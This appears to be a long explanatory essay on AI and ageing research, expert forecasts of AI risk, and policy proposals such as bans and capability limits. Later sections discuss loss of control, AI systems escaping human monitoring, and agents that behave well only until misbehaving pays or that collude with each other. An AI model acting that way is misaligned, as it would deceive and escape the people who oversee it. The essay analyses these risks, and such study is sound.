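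The main danger is cancer, because a cell that goes too far back may start to divide without control. Matt Kaeberlein, a co-founder of the health company Optispan, told Ledford that the eye is a good place to start because mistakes there are less likely to kill. Treating a whole body would be much harder. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by an expert on cancer cells, expresses doubt that anyone could do it without damaging side effects. The chief scientific officer of Life Biosciences said the company was not attempting whole-body rejuvenation but hoped to achieve it someday.

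Sinclair's laboratory is also testing a mixture of chemicals, SL-100, that might do the same thing in pill form. Griffin reports that it lengthened average lifespan by 25% in mice bred to age very fast. Median lifespan rose by 15.4%, which was not statistically significant, and the study was small, unfinished and unpublished. Another Harvard group tried to rejuvenate whole mice with a chemical mixture and found it either useless or toxic, depending on the dose.

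### What AI has contributed to reprogramming

As far as the company's announcements show, AI played little or no part in the eye trial. The trial's method builds on Yamanaka's experiments of 2006 and the mouse results of 2020. AI has played a larger part in redesigning the proteins that the genes produce.

*Accelerating life sciences research* (August 2025) describes such a project by OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a company that works on extending healthy life. They trained a small model, GPT-4b micro, on protein sequences, biological texts and the three-dimensional structures of proteins, then used it to design improved versions of two of Yamanaka's four proteins. Over 30% of its suggestions for one protein worked better than the natural version in the laboratory, even though they differed from it by more than 100 amino acids on average. Altering proteins by hand usually has a much lower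 success rate. Cells given the best combinations produced more than 50 times as much of the molecules that mark a cell as turning into a stem cell as cells given the natural proteins.

The 50-fold figure refers to markers that show a cell is turning into a stem cell, so it does not mean that the new proteins are 50 times better at rejuvenation. Partial reprogramming has to stop before the cell reaches that state. Stronger proteins might rejuvenate cells more quickly, or they might make it easier to go too far. The experiments used cells in dishes, so they cannot show which of these would happen. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had also invested $180 million of his own money in Retro, which gave both companies a reason to present the results favourably.

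By November 2026 OpenAI had reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, with some help from specialised models in supplying sequences and choosing candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound to their intended target. To work as a drug, a protein must also reach the right tissue, have the right effect there and not provoke the immune system.

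### Why ageing is slow to study

A drug for ageing would take even longer to test than a drug for lung disease. Suppose a pill halved the speed of ageing from the age of 60, and researchers gave it to 1,000 people of that age and a placebo to another 1,000. By the formula above, 57 people in the placebo group would die within five years, compared with 51 in the pill group. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of six. After ten years the totals would be 139 and 111, which would still be only borderline evidence that the pill worked.

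The trial takes so long because the pill does not make anyone younger. Both groups start with a 60-year-old's risk of death, and their risks diverge only gradually. A treatment that reversed ageing would show its effect sooner. If it gave 60-year-olds the risk of 40-year-olds, about 10 of the 1,000 would die in the first five years, and the difference would be clear without statistical analysis.

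Regulators add another obstacle. Griffin notes that the US Food and Drug Administration does not recognise ageing as a disease, so companies have to test their treatments on something else, such as glaucoma. These trials can succeed without showing whether the treatment affects lifespan. Ageing also seems to have several causes, including the loss of chemical marks, the build-up of worn-out cells and changes in how the body uses food. A patient treated for only one may still die from the others at about the same age.

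The data are also limited. A language model learns from trillions of words, but researchers have only 56 days of results from three people whose nerve cells they have partly reprogrammed. No system, however intelligent, can predict from those results what will happen to the cells in ten years.

### What intelligence can and cannot speed up

Amodei accepts most of this. His essay lists limits on even a very intelligent system: the speed of cells and animals, missing data, problems too complex to predict, laws and habits that people will not change quickly, and the laws of physics. He therefore thinks it is useful to ask how much each extra unit of intelligence adds to a task, as an economist might ask about an extra worker or machine. For biology, he expects a lot at first and less later. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, he says he is "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year".

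He replies to the sceptics that intelligence can find ways round some of these limits, such as by designing experiments that yield more information in the same time or replacing a study in animals with a faster one in cells. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well can be tested on about a ninth as many. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, 162 people in the placebo group fell ill, compared with 8 in the vaccinated group, and the companies had that result less than four months after the main trial began.

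That example helps his case for infections and some cancers more than for ageing. People catch a virus within weeks, while slower ageing takes years to make a difference, however large the effect. Amodei proposes looking for a reliable measure of ageing that changes within months, so that researchers need not wait for people to die. Such a measure would help a great deal, but researchers would first have to check it against how long people live, and the clocks that Insilico used have not passed that test for any drug.

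Others think Amodei is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, a reader objects that he seems to imagine AI staying slightly above the best humans for 5 to 10 years, when it might become far more intelligent in that time. Amodei had already written in a footnote that he expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect on biology will be smaller than people imagine because each further gain in intelligence adds less. The disagreement depends on whether biology can be done mostly by calculation. A superintelligence that could accurately simulate a human body could test a drug for ageing in an afternoon, and Amodei's limits would matter much less. Without such a simulation, even a system a thousand times more capable would have to wait for patients to age to see whether the drug worked.

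Genewein and colleagues take no position on whether ageing can be cured. They list organisms among the systems that may be too complex to simulate precisely, and think the known limits on intelligence do not settle the question. No known law of physics forbids a cure. Some turtles live for well over a century, as Amodei points out, so living tissue can last much longer than it does in people.

Results may therefore arrive in a different order from the one people hope for. Researchers can learn within a year or two whether a treatment for a particular disease works, and AI is already helping to find some of these treatments. Treatments that reverse ageing in a single organ could follow at a similar pace if the eye trial and others like it go well. A pill that only slowed ageing would take longest to prove. If researchers began giving it to people of 60 in 2030, those people would be about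 70 before anyone could be reasonably sure it had worked.

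## What outcomes people expect and what they propose to do (2023 to 2026)

Many people who study advanced AI expect an outcome somewhere between the two that get the most attention, an end to ageing and human extinction. In some of their scenarios, everyone lives in comfort but hardly anyone has a say in what happens next. What people want done depends largely on which outcome they fear most. People who fear a hostile AI system want nobody to build one, but those more worried about a tyrant may want everyone to have advanced AI.

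### Abundance, and who would get it

After writing about the dangers of superintelligence, Bostrom considered its best case in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. He assumes that the machines do what people want and that politics goes well. In this scenario, machines do every job, including research, better and more cheaply than people, and can make almost anything the laws of physics allow.

Bostrom asks what people would do all day. He considers the loss of paid work the smaller problem, because people could fill the time with leisure. The larger problem is that many leisure activities would also lose their point once a machine could supply the result. Someone who runs to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and a parent might find that a machine was better at raising their child. Bostrom suggests people could still set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game, or keep up traditions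 that count only if a person does them.

Many critics worry that once nobody needs human workers, people without a share in the machines will have nothing to sell, however cheap goods become. The book assumes this problem away. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects "widespread flourishing at a level that is currently difficult to imagine", but adds that nothing guarantees it and that a small group could end up with the power instead.

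### Power in a few hands

Rulers have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak documents and workers can strike. A government or company whose machines did all these people's work would no longer need their cooperation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks companies cannot control their AI systems today. In a post quoted by CBS News, he wrote that even if they learn to, the result will be superintelligences that obey "a tiny handful of people".

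A lead in AI might also widen by itself. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg imagines a self-improving system that finds a way to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power. With 1% of the world's computing power, it would then match all other AI systems combined.

So far no company has gained this kind of lead, and Zuckerberg observes that rivals copy innovations within months. But that has been true while people did most of the research, and it might not hold once a system can improve itself. Others think it is a mistake to wait for superintelligence before worrying about power. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who does not expect superintelligence to arrive, wrote that the risk is "the technofascists", not the software, and Common Dreams points out that existing systems can already help governments with mass surveillance and automated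 warfare.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described a slower route that requires no hostile machine or dictator. They write that the risks may come from "complex interactions between multiple societal systems", each drifting away from human control (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

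The argument starts from the premise that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over most paid work, a government that had relied on income tax would rely instead on taxes from a few AI companies, so it would have more reason to please those companies than its citizens. The companies would use some of their profits to lobby against rules that protect human jobs, which would speed up the change. People could still vote, but they would have lost most of their other means of influencing the government.

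One objection is that if the systems do what their owners ask, citizens could use them to spot the problem and organise against it, and people who own shares could live well without working. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition works against this, because a company that keeps people in charge of decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down falls behind its neighbours. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it, even if most people dislike the result. Societies have sometimes solved such problems by agreeing on common rules, as they did with child labour, so the outcome isn't inevitable.

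### Slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any of this will happen quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the building and the work around small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, because new methods must become useful products, and organisations must then change their habits, rules and staff. They also think people will stay in control by using AI themselves, and that supervising it will become a growing share of human work.

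Unlike electricity, however, a sufficiently general AI could help install itself by rewriting a company's software, training its staff and handling the paperwork. This would remove some of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on.

The evidence so far is mixed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that most forecasters were right that AI would not have a large effect on economic output or employment by October 2026. AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, faster than superforecasters had predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is about how quickly AI spreads through the economy, so a sharp rise in output or unemployment within a few years would refute it, but breakthroughs in mathematics do not.

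### What AI researchers say about extinction

The best-known figures come from surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts. In 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals or conferences. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other people have since asked different groups nearly the same question.

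| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Audience at a public event at Harvard | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | 10% | – |

The researchers' means are much higher than their medians because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%.

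AI Impacts collected the second set of answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. About half of those who answered the extinction question put the chance at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that another quarter put it at 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

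Only a tenth of the people invited replied, and nobody knows how the others would have answered. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

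*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists three likely reasons for the much higher figure. The audience at Harvard had chosen to attend an event on the subject. The organisers had also added that AI development would continue "unimpeded", which rules out government intervention. The third reason is two more years of progress in AI.

The language models' estimates varied far less than people's do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of the estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement adds little evidence about the risk, because the models learned from much of the same writing, including discussion of the surveys.

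### Newer panels

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts answered a survey in several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing how the group replied. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. They still put five risks above 10% with realistic precautions, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power.

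These numbers are for much smaller disasters than extinction, though they sound worse than the numbers in the extinction surveys. The experts counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, an amount Hurricane Katrina exceeded in 2005.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tracks the same people's views over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that it includes AI experts and superforecasters, and that most of the superforecasters scored in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament funded by the US government. In 2025 the experts expected AI to be the "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their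 AI timelines* reports that by May 2026 both groups expected AI to have a bigger effect than they had nine months earlier.

### What named individuals say

Estimates by people inside the companies became front-page news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, responded with his own estimate.

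| Person | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI kills everyone, perhaps within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
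| Max Tegmark, MIT | Well above 50% | People lose control within decades, if the race has no limits |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | Over 95% | "Doom", without an exact definition |

Hinton told the BBC that his figure "doesn't seem unreasonable", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Nanda calls his own figure absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Nanda and Irving gave their figures in interviews with the research group Palisade, which admits that it found its speakers through its own contacts and that safety researchers are over-represented. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Yudkowsky's figure, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives Amodei's.

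### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread in risk estimates comes from people answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists an estimate of 46% for Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. This was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20%. By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

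The estimates also differ in their deadlines. Hubinger's 10% per decade would add up to about 55% by the end of the century if the rate stayed the same (1 − 0.9^7.5). The researchers' median of 10% has no deadline, so Hubinger's estimate is much more alarming even though both figures are 10%. The risk may not stay constant, though, and most of it could fall in the few years when superintelligence first appears.

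Some people estimate the chance of disaster if someone builds superintelligence, while others also account for the chance that nobody does. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that it arrives this century, and a 20% chance of disaster if it does, would give 20% by the first method and 10% by the second. Readers of Hanania's article similarly pointed out that optimists may give low estimates because they expect governments to prevent a disaster, in which case those estimates are not an argument against regulation.

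Small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 2042. It asked others when machines could take over every occupation, and their median answer was 2098. The two events are nearly the same, so the 56-year gap suggests that many researchers did not have a settled view.

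Even one person can have several figures. Lists of estimates put Hinton at 10–20% in one place and 50% in another. He has said his own impression is above 50%, but he lowers it because people he respects are less worried.

### How well forecasters have done

Nobody can yet check forecasts of extinction, but Todd has checked 18 months of forecasts about AI's progress and concludes that nearly everyone underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Someone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

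| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems (researchers' median) | About 2054 | Apparently in September 2026 |

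Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given a problem like the last one a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2027. He says he was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so his early forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also underestimated small gains in test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and a few more doublings bring a model close to full marks.

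By the same scoring, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace described in AI 2027, a scenario that many people had thought extreme.

This record is a reason to expect powerful AI earlier than the average forecaster does, but it is weaker evidence about whether the result will be good. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. The superforecasters have since done worse at predicting the speed of AI progress. That weakens the case for preferring their estimate, though forecasters who misjudge when a technology will arrive may still be right about how dangerous it is.

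### Bostrom's calculation

Many people conclude from such probabilities that nobody should build superintelligence until it is much safer. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that waiting also has a downside, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might have saved many of them. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

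His simplest model counts only the expected years of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching then offers more years than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

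This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years that people already have. The result depends heavily on how much medicine extends life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to those 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33% (1 − 40/60).

Most people do not value their lives in this way, and many care less about a distant year than about the next one. If each year's delay reduces the value of a year of life by 3%, one of the rates Bostrom considers, the 40 years are worth about 18 years at full value and the 1,400 only about 33. The limit therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

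Someone may also value each extra year a little less than the one before. With a figure that Bostrom takes from health economics, doubling a life makes it only 1.67 times as good, so this person would refuse a coin toss between living twice as long and dying now. But they would still value 1,400 years about 14 times as much as 40, and would accept up to a 93% risk of death to get them. Someone who thought years after 70 were worth nothing would have far less to gain. Bostrom rejects that view, suspecting that people hold it only because old age now brings poor health.

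### When waiting makes it safer

The choice is rarely between now and never. Safety researchers might reduce the risk if they had more time, though people would go on dying while they worked. In Bostrom's model, let p be the risk that remains and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ = 2.5% before superintelligence and m₁ = 0.07% after a success. Solving his equations shows that another year's wait is worthwhile as long as

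r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁.

The left side is how much a year of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded, with a small allowance for the year lived while waiting. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the left side is about 5 percentage points and the right side about 1.2, so waiting is better. When the risk has fallen to 19%, the two sides are equal, and under his formula that is the best time to launch. The table gives the best waiting times.

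| Risk today | Falls 2% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When progress is slow, waiting does more harm than good unless the risk is very high. When progress is fast, the work is soon done, so the wait is short. For a 50% risk, the longest waits occur when progress is between these extremes. Valuing distant years less makes people willing to wait longer, and a discount rate of 3% a year extends the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years.

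Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a working AGI, because they can test the real system and use it to help with the work. He therefore recommends an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until then and pausing before full release, usually for months or a few years.

### When future generations count

All these figures leave out people not yet born. Bostrom set their interests aside for later work. In a forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he admits that this work "might never get done".

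Including future generations changes the answer more than any other adjustment, because extinction, unlike ordinary deaths, would end humanity's future. Suppose that humanity has a 90% chance of a long future without superintelligence, and that such a future would be equally good with it. Building superintelligence would then worsen humanity's prospects if it carried more than a 10% risk of extinction, even if everyone alive today would gain years of life on average.

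The best time to launch also changes, because the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity replaces the yearly chance of an individual's death as the main reason not to wait. If that chance is 0.1%, and success would remove it, then a 50% risk from AI that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting 38 years instead of 9. By then the risk from AI would be below 1%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used a similar approach and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could still be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk, which is worrying if such people run the AI companies.

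The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom insists that his models do not imply any policy. They leave open who may gamble on AI on behalf of eight billion people, whose interests conflict. Someone who is 85 or gravely ill cannot wait as long for a safer system as a healthy 20-year-old can. The case for hurrying would weaken if ordinary medicine slowed ageing first, because fewer people would then die while waiting.

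### A ban on superintelligence

The most restrictive proposals come from people who think no current method could keep a superintelligence under control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and many other prominent people signed the statement.

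The statement did not specify how to enforce a ban or how much agreement would be enough to lift it. A quarter of researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, so broad agreement looks far off. Critics can fairly argue that the ban would be permanent in practice, though supporters can answer that researchers should not go ahead while they are this divided.

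*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban artificial superintelligence under American law. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek agreements with other countries. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

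Its definition of superintelligence is much broader than usual. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call that AGI, and a court might decide that some existing models qualify. The definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability that would be hard to test for in advance.

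Opponents of such a pause usually point to China. Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead if its models are delayed by even a month. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, replied in Common Dreams that China worries about these risks too and that giving up on an agreement so early is "a loser attitude".

Bostrom lists other ways in which a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret military projects or to less careful countries. Chips would keep improving, so AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, leaving no time to adapt to weaker systems first. A worldwide ban strict enough to prevent cheating might need a police apparatus that is itself dangerous. These are possibilities rather than predictions, and an agreement with inspections that also bound the military would avoid several of them. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over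 self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a middle course in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent AI becomes "relative to people". The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which has become harder as models have improved.

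Their unusual reason was that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough to justify building something a thousand times more capable than people. "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," Altman wrote in a post quoted by NDTV Profit (2026).

OpenAI's 2026 proposal for limits on superintelligence leaves open who would enforce them and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about enforcement. It suggested a cap on how fast AI's abilities could grow each year and an international agency, like the one for nuclear energy, with the power to inspect developers.

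It also relies on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, had already objected that companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a page equally well but one splits it into 30% more tokens, that model's loss per token will be 23% lower and it will seem closer to the limit. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character instead. More fundamentally, perplexity compares a model with a text rather than a person, so it cannot show how far the model exceeds people.

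Altman and Brockman want common standards so that careful companies do not lose out to careless ones. They say OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and that this put it at a disadvantage to competitors. SMARTmania reports that Irving thinks the companies exaggerate this problem and could stop on their own. A pause by one company would do little to stop its rivals, but it would at least show that the company meant what it said.

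### Superintelligence for everyone

Zuckerberg fears concentrated power more than powerful machines, so he wants to give everyone a personal superintelligence. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but that trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He expects wide access to have the same balancing effect in business and computer security. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a company to train powerful models and keep them to itself.

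The argument works best where attack and defence are about equally easy, as in court, where each side gets a turn and a judge decides. It works less well for pathogens, because the victims get no such turn and a thousand people with good intentions may not be able to undo what one person releases. Zuckerberg accepts that there are few precedents for judging the biological risk. He suggests controlling dangerous materials, speeding up the approval of cures, and changing course if harmful cases appear, though by then it might be too late to prevent a pandemic.

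His answer to loss of control is also weak. He reasons that people will not adopt personal agents they can't trust, so if billions of people use them, developers must have solved alignment. But people can trust a system that only seems trustworthy, and an agent may behave well only until it has more to gain by misbehaving. A balance among agents would not protect people either if the agents found it easier to cooperate with each other.

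Zuckerberg also recognizes that a company that refuses to let its AI improve itself will fall behind, while one that allows it could produce the single dominant system he fears. He proposes that Meta and others build enough computers to let AI improve itself while using most of the capacity for goals that people choose. But by his own arithmetic, a system with a hundredfold advantage needs only 1% of the computers to equal all the rest. Using most of the computers for people's goals would therefore not guarantee a balance of power, which would depend on several companies reaching self-improvement at about the same time.

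Three months later Alexandr Wang, who runs Zuckerberg's superintelligence laboratory, warned against handing society over to AI and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of what Wang said but pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to step in. Fithian proposed instead that companies stop training new frontier models at once and that governments negotiate an international deal with China.
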